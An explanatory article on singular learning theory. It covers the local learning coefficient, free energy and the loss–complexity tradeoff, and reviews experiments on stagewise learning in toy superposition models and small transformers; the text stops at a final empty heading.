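# Do learners acquire simple structure first? The loss–complexity tradeoff in singular learning theory

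## What are a loss, a phase and a learning coefficient?

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed with his students and collaborators over more than two decades. It covers statistical models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Many theorems of textbook statistics do not hold for these models. The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will settle on simple but inaccurate solutions when it has little data, then move to more accurate and complex ones as it gets more. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference, and researchers have mostly had to rely on experiments to study whether gradient descent follows the same order.

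In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, with about three million parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, and it learned simple patterns first. Over roughly the first 900 training steps, it learned to guess whatever token usually follows the current one. By the end of that stage, its predictions were close to the actual frequencies of token pairs in the data. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it began to use the positions of tokens and got much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. Then, up to about step 17,000, it formed an "induction circuit", a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same continuation will follow again. For example, if an unusual surname has followed "Professor"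 once on a page, an induction circuit can predict it the next time, which a table of pair frequencies can't do. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the run from other random starting points, but they present the result as a case study and warn that models with other architectures or training data may develop differently.

The theory replaces the loose words "crude" and "finer" with two numbers for each solution, one measuring how inaccurate it is and the other how complex it is.

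### Loss and training

A neural network is a formula with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as w. Once w is fixed, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer y for a given input x. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the data. For n data points it is the average negative log-likelihood:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

A network that gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on that token. If the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Squared error, the usual loss for predicting quantities, is also a negative log probability, up to constants, if the noise is assumed to be Gaussian. The training loss L_n is computed from the data in hand, while the population loss L(w) averages over the whole distribution that the data come from. The theory describes the shape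 of L, although nobody can compute L exactly for real text or images.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random parameters. It takes a small random batch of data, computes a small change to the parameters that would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. At any moment there is exactly one setting of w.

### Prior, posterior and phase

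A Bayesian learner has no single setting. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over all parameter settings before any data arrive, and the data then reweight it. After n data points the result is the posterior, which is proportional to

exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w)

The exponential is the probability that the setting w gives to the whole dataset, so small differences in loss compound as the dataset grows. If one setting's loss is 0.01 lower than another's, the probability it gives to the dataset is about 2.7 times as high after 100 data points and about 22,000 times as high after 1,000.

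Because parameters are continuous, a single setting has zero probability, and only regions can have positive probability. The posterior probability of a region U is the integral of the expression above over U, divided by its integral over the whole parameter space. The integral over U can be large because the settings in U fit the data well, or because U contains a large volume of settings that fit tolerably. A crude solution can therefore hold most of the posterior for a while if it occupies enough volume, even though the posterior density at a more accurate setting very quickly becomes much higher.

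A phase is a region of this sort that surrounds one kind of solution and is compared with other such regions as a single unit. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that compresses six input numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct the original six. Each input has a column of two weights, which can be plotted as an arrow in the plane. In some solutions, the arrows form regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the sixth input is not represented, and the loss is 0.069. In the hexagon, each of the six inputs has its own corner, and the loss falls to 0.048. Chen and colleagues defined the phases by sorting parameter settings according to the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive bias terms. A lopsided pentagon falls in the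 same phase as the regular one.

### Why neural networks are singular

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different probability distributions and every small change in the parameters changes the distribution at a nonzero rate (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere). Fitting a straight line is regular because changing the slope or the intercept changes the line. As data accumulate, the posterior of a regular model narrows into a Gaussian around the best setting. A model that fails either condition is singular, and this Gaussian approximation no longer holds.

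Neural networks clearly fail the conditions. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and output zero otherwise, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's behaviour. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who has worked on much of this research, told the podcast host Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that generic symmetries of this kind are the boring part. They hold more or less everywhere, so they give no solution an advantage. The interesting part is that solutions differ in how freely their parameters can vary. The weights and bias of the sixth input, three parameters in all, are loosely constrained in the pentagon and can change without affecting the loss, whereas all three are tightly constrained in the hexagon.

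### Measuring complexity by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, turns this freedom into a number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as follows. Take a solution w* that is a local minimum of the population loss, and draw a ball around it in which no setting does better. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) behaves like

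V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Often m is 1 and the logarithm disappears. The LLC is the exponent λ.

The simplest case has one parameter, w, and a loss of w². The loss is within ε of its minimum when w is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε is divided by 10,000, the first interval becomes 100 times shorter and the second becomes 10 times shorter.

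In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum looks like a sum of d squares. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. This is the classical rule that complexity is proportional to the number of parameters. Singular models have a smaller λ. Hoogland and colleagues explain that a direction in which the loss is quadratic adds 1/2 to λ, a quartic direction adds 1/4, and a direction that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has three parameters and an LLC of 1, while a regular model with three parameters has an LLC of 3/2. The LLC is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the hexagon has three more constrained parameters and each adds 1/2.

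The logarithm in the definition matters when lines or surfaces of equally good settings cross. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² is zero everywhere on both axes. In the square where w₁ and w₂ each lie between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is within the tolerance ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is still 1/2 but m is 2.

A slowly shrinking volume counts as simplicity because it takes fewer bits to single out the good settings from the rest of the ball. This takes two bits if they fill a quarter of the ball and about twenty if they fill a millionth. Lau and colleagues point out that λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. That number is a quarter for w⁴, a half for w², and 500,000 for a regular model with a million parameters. A flatter minimum is simpler in the sense that its parameters can be specified less precisely. The same exponent measures complexity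 in Watanabe's free energy formula, which the next section covers.

A "flatter" loss lowers the LLC if it rises as a higher power of the distance from the minimum, or doesn't rise at all. The losses w² and 100w² have very different curvature, but both have λ = 1/2, because the interval within tolerance is shorter for the second by the same factor of ten at every ε. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin. Older measures of flatness use only the curvature. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) note that these measures are badly wrong for neural networks, where the curvature is zero in many directions and the standard formula gives an infinite volume.

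### Simple for which model, on which data?

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stress in *You Are What You Eat* that the LLC depends on the distribution that generates the data. A function such as "predict from token pairs" therefore has no LLC of its own. For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts y = w²x. At w = 0 it predicts zero for every input, but λ at that setting changes with the data. If the true answer is always zero, the squared error is proportional to w⁴ and λ = 1/4. If the true answer is −x, which this model can never reach, w = 0 is still the best setting, but the error is proportional to (1 + w²)², which rises from its minimum like 2w², so λ = 1/2.

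The LLC also depends on the network's architecture. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to infer a hidden linear rule from a series of examples. They compared the results with two ideal recipes, one that works for any rule and one that relies on a memorised list of the rules used in training. They could compute each recipe's loss from its formula. But the recipes themselves had no LLC, so they estimated it on trained transformers that behaved like one recipe or the other.

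Lau and colleagues have a more pointed example, which they wrote partly in reply to a critic of the theory, Joar Skalse. Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table, and build a model with one parameter between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

If the lookup table is the true function, the model's error near w = 0 is proportional to w⁸, so its squared error scales as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If the identity is the true function, the squared error near w = 1 scales as (1 − w)² and λ = 1/2. The identity is the simpler function by any ordinary standard, but its larger λ makes it the more complex solution for this model.

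Skalse objected that it is circular to explain networks' apparent tendency to learn simple functions by a bias towards low LLC. Lau and colleagues accept this, since a low LLC means only that a function is simple for this model to implement. They also find their own example contrived, because the parameters of a real network act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They think it possible that for such models the LLC tracks something less specific to the model. Until someone establishes that conjecture, claims that a function is "simple" in the theory's sense and in the everyday sense need separate evidence.

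### Estimating λ

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of millions of dimensions. The estimator of Lau and colleagues relies on a different symptom of the same geometry: jostle the parameters around a solution, and see how much the loss goes up. In symbols,

λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ), with β = 1/log n

E is the average over settings w drawn at random near w*, with probability proportional to exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term in the exponent makes low-loss settings more likely. The second, whose strength is set by γ, keeps the samples close to w* so that they don't move to another solution. Lau and colleagues draw the samples with a version of SGD that has added noise, which takes about as much compute per sample as one ordinary training step.

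A quick calculation shows why the factor nβ is needed. If the loss is w² and the tether is negligible, the sampling distribution is a Gaussian under which w² averages 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴ the average rise is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of one thousandth would mean an estimated LLC of about 72. The method reproduced the known values for linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, but its reliability in other networks, where no exact value is available for comparison, is a separate question.

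### Two clocks

The theory's prediction is about n, the number of data points, but the language model at the start of this section went through its stages over training steps. Much confusion comes from treating one as the other.

A Bayesian learner with 500 data points has a different posterior from one with 1,000, and each posterior is computed directly from its own dataset by the formula above. A Bayesian transition is a change in the dominant phase between one sample size n and a larger one. A dynamical transition happens during training, when SGD moves a single parameter setting from one kind of solution to another. If a training run draws fresh data at every step, the sample size and the number of steps increase together, so they are easy to confuse. If the run reuses a fixed dataset, n stays constant.

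Chen and colleagues found a transition in their polygon network that occurred in the posterior but that they never saw during SGD training. When they sampled from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, the hexagon replaced the pentagon as the dominant phase between 600 and 700 data points. They then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 data points, more than enough for the hexagon to dominate the posterior. The runs moved through a series of four-cornered solutions, and some went on to the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw one move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Such a transition may be possible but rare. SGD moves in small steps, so if the two regions are far apart or separated by a ridge of high loss, it can stay in one even when the posterior favors the other.

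In grokking, a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, point out that the dataset stays fixed as training continues, so a growing n cannot be the cause. They use the LLC to identify which solution the posterior would favour, but not to predict when SGD will reach it, which depends on the training dynamics.

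Most of the theory's proven results describe what happens as the amount of data grows. Hoogland and colleagues call the step from these results to training an analogy. Murfet told Filan that this step has no rigorous justification so far, and that researchers assume the two processes are alike, make a prediction and test it.

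## Why does the theory predict simple solutions first?

The prediction follows from a formula for the posterior weight of a phase. Let w* be the setting with the lowest loss in the phase, with LLC λ and multiplicity m. The local free energy is the negative log of the phase's posterior weight before normalisation. For large n it is

F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, uses this expansion to compare different regions, or phases, of one model's parameter space. The phase with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight, and a phase whose free energy is lower than another's by 5 has about 150 times its weight. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. When n is small, a phase with a low λ can therefore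 have the lowest free energy despite its higher loss. With enough data, any difference in loss outweighs any difference in λ.

### Where the complexity term comes from

The posterior weight is the integral of exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) over the phase. The data are about 37% as probable under a setting whose loss is 1/n above the minimum as they are under w*, and settings with a much higher loss add almost nothing to the integral. So the integral is roughly exp(−n L_n(w*)) times the volume of the settings within 1/n of the minimum. By the definition of the LLC, with ε = 1/n, this volume shrinks like n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative log gives the λ log n and log log n terms. In a regular model, where λ is half the number of parameters, each parameter adds half a log n to the negative log of the posterior weight, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*.

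The full proof is harder than this sketch because L_n is a random function and the set of best settings can cross itself. Watanabe relies on a theorem from algebraic geometry, proved by Heisuke Hironaka, that guarantees a change of coordinates that makes the excess loss near the minimum a product of even powers of the new coordinates.

There is another way to read λ log n, as a running total. Watanabe shows that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on the next data point equals the expected rise in free energy from n to n + 1. Since λ log n rises by about λ/n at each data point, a learner confined to one phase has an expected loss on new data of about

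L(w*) + λ/n

The extra λ/n arises because the learner is still uncertain about the parameters. Summed over the first n data points, it comes to about λ log n. The free energy is therefore the total loss of a learner that predicts each data point before seeing it. This total is also a code length in the sense of minimum description length.

### When the dominant phase changes

Suppose that phase A is simple and inaccurate, and phase B is complex and accurate. Write Δλ for B's LLC minus A's, and Δloss for A's loss minus B's, so that both numbers are positive. If the lower-order terms are equal, subtracting the two free energies gives

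log(posterior odds of A over B) = Δλ log n − n Δloss

A dominates while this is positive, which is the same as

n / log n < Δλ / Δloss

The left side increases with n from n = 3 onwards, so the switch from A to B happens only once. The critical sample size is the value of n where the two sides are equal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this rule to argue that a dataset could specify the intended solution perfectly and still be too small for that solution to dominate.

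Suppose solution A has λ = 10 and a loss of 0.50, and solution B has λ = 40 and a loss of 0.47. The posterior switches from A to B when n/log n equals Δλ/Δloss = 30/0.03 = 1,000, which happens at about n = 9,100. At n = 1,000, A's free energy is 500 + 69 = 569 and B's is 470 + 276 = 746, so B has practically no posterior weight. At n = 20,000, B's free energy is lower by about 300. Near the switch, each extra data point changes the difference in free energy by about 0.027, so about 165 extra data points take the posterior from 90% on A to 90% on B.

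These figures use the population loss, and the loss on a real dataset will differ from it by chance. Suppose the difference between the log-probabilities A and B give to a single data point has a standard deviation of 0.25. Over 9,100 data points, the total difference typically differs from its expected value by about 24, enough to move the switch about 900 data points either way. The switch would still be abrupt compared with the size of the dataset, but its position would vary between datasets.

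The simple phase also stays dominant after it stops being the better predictor. By the formula L + λ/n, B has the lower expected loss on new data as soon as n passes 1,000. But at that point B's free energy is still 177 higher than A's, and it takes about 8,100 more data points to fall to A's level. Watanabe points out that, in general, the phase with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest expected error.

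### Which phases are skipped

The simpler of two phases comes first, but if there are more than two, some may never dominate. For example, two candidate phases, C and D, might lie between A and B in both loss and complexity. C has λ = 30 and a loss of 0.485, and D has λ = 20 and a loss of 0.48. The table gives the free energy of each phase, calculated from the two leading terms.

| Phase | λ | Loss | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 30,000 |
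|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 569 | 5,092 | 15,103 |
| D | 20 | 0.48 | 618 | 4,984 | 14,606 |
| C | 30 | 0.485 | 692 | 5,126 | 14,859 |
| B | 40 | 0.47 | 746 | 5,068 | 14,512 |

If only A, B and C are available, the posterior moves directly from A to B because C never has the lowest free energy. B has lower free energy than C from about n = 5,800 and overtakes A at 9,100, while C would not overtake A until about 12,600. If D is available instead of C, it overtakes A at about n = 4,200 and dominates until B overtakes it at about 19,800.

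A plot explains the difference. Put λ on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, and draw each phase as a point. Dividing the free energy by n gives

loss + λ (log n)/n

All points with the same value of this expression lie on a straight line with slope −(log n)/n. The dominant phase is the first point that a line with this slope touches as it moves up from below. For small n the line is steep and touches a phase on the left, with low complexity. As n grows, the line flattens and the point of contact moves to the right. The line can only touch the lower convex hull, the boundary a string would follow if pulled tight underneath the points. At λ = 30, the segment from A to B has a height of 0.48, and C lies above it. At λ = 20, its height is 0.49, and D lies below it.

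Chen and colleagues derive the same condition for a sequence of transitions. Each step must remove less loss per unit of added complexity than the step before, so the path on the plot gets flatter. If measured stages of training traced a path that got steeper, they could not be a sequence of Bayesian transitions in the same order, at least while the lower-order terms are negligible.

### Cost per unit of loss removed

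The slope of the line also sets the threshold for when an addition to a solution lowers the free energy. At a given n, the addition must reduce the loss by more than (log n)/n for each unit of λ it adds. This threshold is about 0.007 at 1,000 data points and 0.000014 at a million.

This matters most when a network can acquire several structures independently. Watanabe lists the rule that learning coefficients add if the excess loss is a sum of functions of separate parameters and the prior treats those parameters as independent. Suppose that the reductions in loss add as well. The posterior then includes a structure once n times the loss it removes exceeds log n times the λ it adds, regardless of the other structures.

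Suppose a complex structure adds 30 to λ and removes 0.1 of loss, while a simple one adds 3 and removes 0.001. The ratio of added λ to loss removed is 300 for the complex structure, which appears at about n = 2,300, and 3,000 for the simple one, which appears only at about n = 31,000. A solution with only the simple structure would be the next simplest after the starting point, but it never dominates. "Simple first" is therefore a slight misnomer. The order depends on complexity per unit of loss removed, so a complicated pattern that accounts for much of the loss comes before a trivial one that accounts for little.

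On the forum LessWrong, Dmitry Vaintrob illustrates this idea informally with French verbs. A program with limited memory should include the rule for regular verbs before the forms of a rare irregular one, because the rule covers far more cases relative to the code it needs. Vaintrob divides the importance of each part of a program by its complexity, and imagines a programmer who drops any part whose ratio is below a cutoff. In the Bayesian version, the cutoff is (log n)/n, which falls as the number of data points n grows.

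Vaintrob also warns that real programs and networks rarely divide into neatly separate parts, which changes the calculation. Suppose the more complex structure has two halves, each adding 15 to λ, and neither lowers the loss without the other. A solution with only one half has a higher λ but no lower loss, so it never dominates, and both halves appear together at about n = 2,300. If a later structure can reuse parts of an earlier one, it adds less to λ and appears sooner than it would alone. Predicting the order therefore requires λ and the loss for whole solutions, not just a list of their parts.

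### What the prediction assumes

Watanabe's theorem assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, that the parameter space is bounded, and that the population loss is an analytic function of the parameters, which rules out kinks. ReLU networks can break this last condition. Chen and colleagues found that the loss of their small network is not analytic at the four-cornered solutions. The theorem also requires the random variation in a setting's excess loss to shrink along with its average. That fails, for example, if two settings in a phase have the same lowest population loss but make different predictions. Their total losses on a particular dataset then differ by an amount of order √n, which is larger than log n.

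Even when the conditions hold, the formula describes the limit of large n, whereas a critical sample size is finite. For the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², λ is 1/2 because the quadratic term is larger very close to the minimum. But this affects the posterior weight only when the tolerance 1/n is around a hundred-millionth, so until n reaches the tens of millions, the weight behaves as if λ were 1/4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the tension in using an asymptotic formula for comparisons at finite n, and say that theory alone may not be enough to determine when such comparisons are valid. For their own network, they advise against reading much into the formula's agreement with the sampled posterior below about 400 data points.

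The rule for the critical sample size also assumes that the lower-order terms of the two phases cancel, and they often won't. These terms include a contribution from the prior, as Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. If the prior is a standard Gaussian, that contribution is half the squared length of the parameter vector, plus a constant, so solutions with large weights have a higher free energy. The hexagon in Chen and colleagues' network has larger weights than the pentagon. Without the prior's contribution, the formula predicts a switch between them at about 445 data points. Chen and colleagues included it and calculated 601, much closer to the 600 to 700 they observed.

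A larger difference could make the prediction wrong. If B's squared length in the running example were 1,000 greater than A's, B's free energy would be 500 higher at every n, and the switch would move from 9,100 to about 26,900 data points. A difference of 1,000 is small for a network with a million weights, whose squared length under this prior is typically about a million. The differences in λ would probably be larger in such a network too, but they might not outweigh the prior.

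If the simpler phase also has the lower loss, there is no tradeoff. Both leading terms favour that phase, and it dominates from the start. Carroll and colleagues expected this for transformers trained on very few hidden rules, where memorising them should be both simpler and more accurate than the general recipe. The theory predicts that a crude solution comes first only when the more accurate solution is also more complex.

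If two phases have exactly the same loss, the transition goes from the more complex phase to the simpler one. The loss terms cancel, and the posterior odds of the simpler phase grow like n raised to the power Δλ. Suppose Δλ is 2 and the lower-order terms favour the more complex phase by 12. The complex phase dominates until log n reaches 6, at about 400 data points, and the simpler one dominates after that. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls these transitions "Type-B", and calls those in which loss falls and complexity rises "Type-A". Type-B transitions are relevant to grokking, where a network may move between two solutions that both fit its training data.

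This matters even when the losses are not exactly equal. If B's loss in the running example were only a millionth lower than A's, A's lead would keep growing until n reached 30 million, and B would not overtake it until n reached about 600 million. On any dataset of ordinary size, adding data would therefore increase the simpler phase's lead.

### No training steps in the formula

These calculations don't include the number of training steps, so with a fixed dataset of 5,000 points and only A and B available, the formula gives A as the dominant phase no matter how long the network trains.

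*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested whether the difference in free energy between two solutions predicts how long a network takes to move from one to the other. It found mixed evidence in two small systems.

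## Does measured complexity rise as networks learn?

In the few networks where researchers have tracked both the loss and the estimated LLC, the LLC estimate usually rises as the loss falls, but it also falls for long stretches of some training runs. A rise doesn't establish that the LLC determines which solution comes next, because other explanations of training also predict a rise.

### Polygons in a toy model

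The most exact test is the polygon network of Chen and colleagues, who could identify many of its solutions and calculate some of their LLCs from theory. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced this kind of network in 2022 as the "toy model of superposition", to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The six columns of W are the arrows in the plane, and b holds the six biases. In the version Chen and colleagues studied, only one of the six inputs is nonzero at a time, and its value is random between 0 and 1.

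An input affects its own output and leaks into the outputs whose arrows point in similar directions. Negative biases reduce the leak. In the pentagon, an input of 1 produces 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbouring output. The hexagon's arrows are closer together, so 0.25 leaks into each neighbour. But the pentagon omits the sixth input, which accounts for 0.056 of its loss of 0.069.

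The posterior passes from the pentagon to the hexagon at about the sample size that the free energy formula predicts. Chen and colleagues also started SGD runs from 30 random points near a four-cornered solution, so that the runs would pass through high-loss solutions. Fewer than ten runs moved from one solution to another. In those that did, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. In another 400 runs, started from posterior samples at n = 100, the loss again settled at the levels of known solutions, and the solutions with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs.

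This is weaker evidence than it looks, because SGD tends to lower the loss, and most lower-loss solutions in this network have a higher LLC. A process that jumped at random to any lower-loss solution, regardless of complexity, would show much the same pattern.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose a more specific link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves a network from one phase to another, there is also a Bayesian transition between the same two phases, its "antecedent," at some sample size. A Bayesian transition need not have a dynamical counterpart, so the hypothesis is consistent with their experiments, in which SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. But this means the sequence of Bayesian transitions can't be used to predict what training will do.

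They saw eight kinds of transition during training and compared the free energy curves of the phases involved. In one transition, a four-cornered solution turned into the pentagon. The LLC rose by about 2 and the loss fell by 0.035, so the two curves cross at about n = 380. The analysis suggests antecedents for six of the transitions but was inconclusive for the other two, where the curves would cross at such small n that slight errors in the LLC or the constant terms could remove the crossing.

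The hypothesis also passed a harder test, which a random series of downhill jumps could fail. In the sequences Chen and colleagues observed, each step removed less loss per unit of added complexity than the step before, as a series of Bayesian transitions must. But they had to estimate the LLCs of the four-cornered solutions, and several estimates have standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0, more than the difference in LLC between many neighbouring solutions.

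Even a transition with an antecedent may lead to a solution with less posterior weight at the sample size used in training. For example, some runs moved from the pentagon to a slightly better version of it, which always outputs 1/12, the average value, for the missing sixth input. The change lowers the loss by 0.007. It also raises the LLC by 1.5, because the sixth input's arrow and bias are no longer free to vary. With the constants that Chen and colleagues used, the free energies of the two pentagons cross at about n = 1,600. But the training set had only 1,000 data points, and at that size the free energy is about 121 for the plain pentagon, 124 for the improved one and 113 for the hexagon. SGD had moved to a solution with about a thirtieth of the posterior weight of the one it left, and it had not reached the hexagon, which had the most weight.

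The improved pentagon does not dominate the posterior at any n, since either the plain pentagon or the hexagon always has a lower free energy. It still counts as having an antecedent because the hypothesis only requires two phases to swap places in the ranking. A network could satisfy the hypothesis while passing through phases that a Bayesian learner would skip.

Neubauer and Assis ran about 4,000 further experiments with networks of this type, using inputs of 0 and 1 and varying how many were nonzero at once. Solutions with lower loss again tended to have higher LLC estimates. When the inputs were very sparse, the best solutions were hexagons, but runs that started near random four-cornered solutions seldom found them. Many got stuck with a "dead" unit, which starts with small weights and a large negative bias and never becomes active. Hexagons turned up more often in a few extra runs with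 a step size ten times as large. The free energy formula can't explain this difference because it has no term for step size.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Anish Lakkapragada found mixed evidence on whether free energy predicts the timing of transitions. Lakkapragada tested a rule borrowed from chemistry, under which the waiting time should depend exponentially on the change in free energy. In 60 polygon networks, the fitted relationship had the opposite sign from the prediction. A cruder way of detecting transitions gave the predicted sign, so Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive. In 168 networks that grokked an arithmetic task, the sign was as predicted but the fit was poor.

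### Stages in small transformers

Nobody has a catalogue of solutions for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues started with the LLC instead. They estimated it at many points during training, marked a stage boundary wherever the smoothed curve levelled off, and then looked for what the network had learned in each stage. They did this for the small language model described earlier and for a transformer with about 50,000 parameters trained on in-context linear regression, the task of inferring a hidden linear rule from a series of examples.

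| Network | Training steps | What changes | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Learns the frequencies of token pairs | Rises |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and uses token positions | Rises |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Forms components that look back at the previous token | Falls |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Completes the induction circuit | Rises |
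| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples | Rises |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples | Rises |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights shrink to near zero | Falls |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers | Falls |

Both networks also had a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main developments in the language model's fifth stage as undetermined.

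The first two stages of each run fit the theory well. Each network starts with a crude rule that ignores most of its input, then acquires a more accurate and complex one. The match between LLC plateaus and changes in behaviour is also unlikely to be an accident of one run, because the language model's first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, as did all five regression stages. The LLC also picked up changes that simpler measurements missed, since two standard measures of curvature revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in the regression network.

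Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, how much they smooth the curve, and how flat it must be to count as a plateau. They also chose which behaviours to measure, partly from earlier research on induction circuits. The boundaries are useful markers of development, but we can't infer from their agreement with the chosen behaviours what caused either.

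A single LLC for the whole network can also hide differences in how complexity develops across its parts during the same stage. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), George Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of two-layer language model and estimated a separate LLC for each attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to use. The heads' LLC curves started out similar and then diverged, and different types of head showed distinctive patterns.

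### When complexity falls

The falls in the LLC are hard to dismiss as a brief interruption. In the regression network they last from step 40,000 to step 320,000, more than half of the 500,000-step run. The network's predictions on typical sequences keep improving during this time.

A fall in both loss and complexity is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Unless lower-order terms favoured the earlier phase, the lack of a tradeoff means the posterior would have concentrated on the later phase from the start. No Bayesian transition would then underlie the dynamical one, and the regression network would be a counterexample. It isn't a decisive counterexample, because nobody has shown that the network is in a well-defined phase at the beginning and end of each stage.

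Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the shrinking weights partly explain why the regression network becomes simpler. Many of these weights belong to layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals passing between layers. When they approach zero, the network's prediction depends on only a handful of its 64 internal dimensions. Weights attached to the other dimensions then hardly matter, which would lower the LLC. The shrinking happened without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that explicitly discourage complex solutions. But the argument strictly holds only if the weights reach zero, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know whether it explains the whole fall in the LLC.

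They point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not normally settle first on the more complex of two equally accurate solutions. SGD might, because it can only move from its current parameters. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

The fall in the language model's LLC is shorter, and its cause is unclear, though interactions between attention heads might be involved. In a one-layer version of the model, the estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, as the network was approaching its best match to the token-pair frequencies. So the LLC can fall while a network is learning one of the simplest patterns in its data.

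### How reliable are the estimates?

All these curves depend on an estimator that is theoretically justified at a local minimum of the loss, but a network partway through training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by keeping the sampler close to the current parameters, but they have no theory explaining why this works. They also used a setting that the standard formula would prescribe for a dataset of only 100 sequences, which makes sampling easier but gives a coarser view of the loss around each solution.

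Some of the LLC estimates for the polygon network were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the sampler, which sometimes moved from the solution they were measuring to one with a lower loss. The estimator is based on how much the loss rises around a solution, so such a move makes the estimate too low.

A sampler is more likely to slip away from a high-loss solution, which networks pass through early in training, so this error could exaggerate a rise in the LLC or even create one. Chen and colleagues addressed this by using smaller sampling steps and discarding samplers that had slipped. The estimates for the pentagon and hexagon then came close to the exact values, and the ordering of the solutions agreed with theory. The rise in the polygon network is probably real, but the size of each jump is less certain.

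Lakkapragada's tests on simpler models point to another source of error. For a linear network of limited rank, the estimates had the predicted shape but were about 13% too low. For polynomials, the estimates were below the theoretical value, which is half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada attributes this to the restricted range of inputs, which supposedly lets different coefficients give the same function, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A likelier explanation is that high powers of a number smaller than one barely affect the loss, so the sampler treats their coefficients as free when they are only loosely constrained.

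Nobody knows the true LLC of large models, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check on LLC estimates. They used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and measured, at a series of training checkpoints, how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with higher LLC estimates were generally harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing each weight less precisely, the relationship was close to a straight line over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates track something real at a scale about 2,000 times that of the small language model, but it doesn't test whether complexity controls what a model learns next.

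### Does the LLC determine the order?

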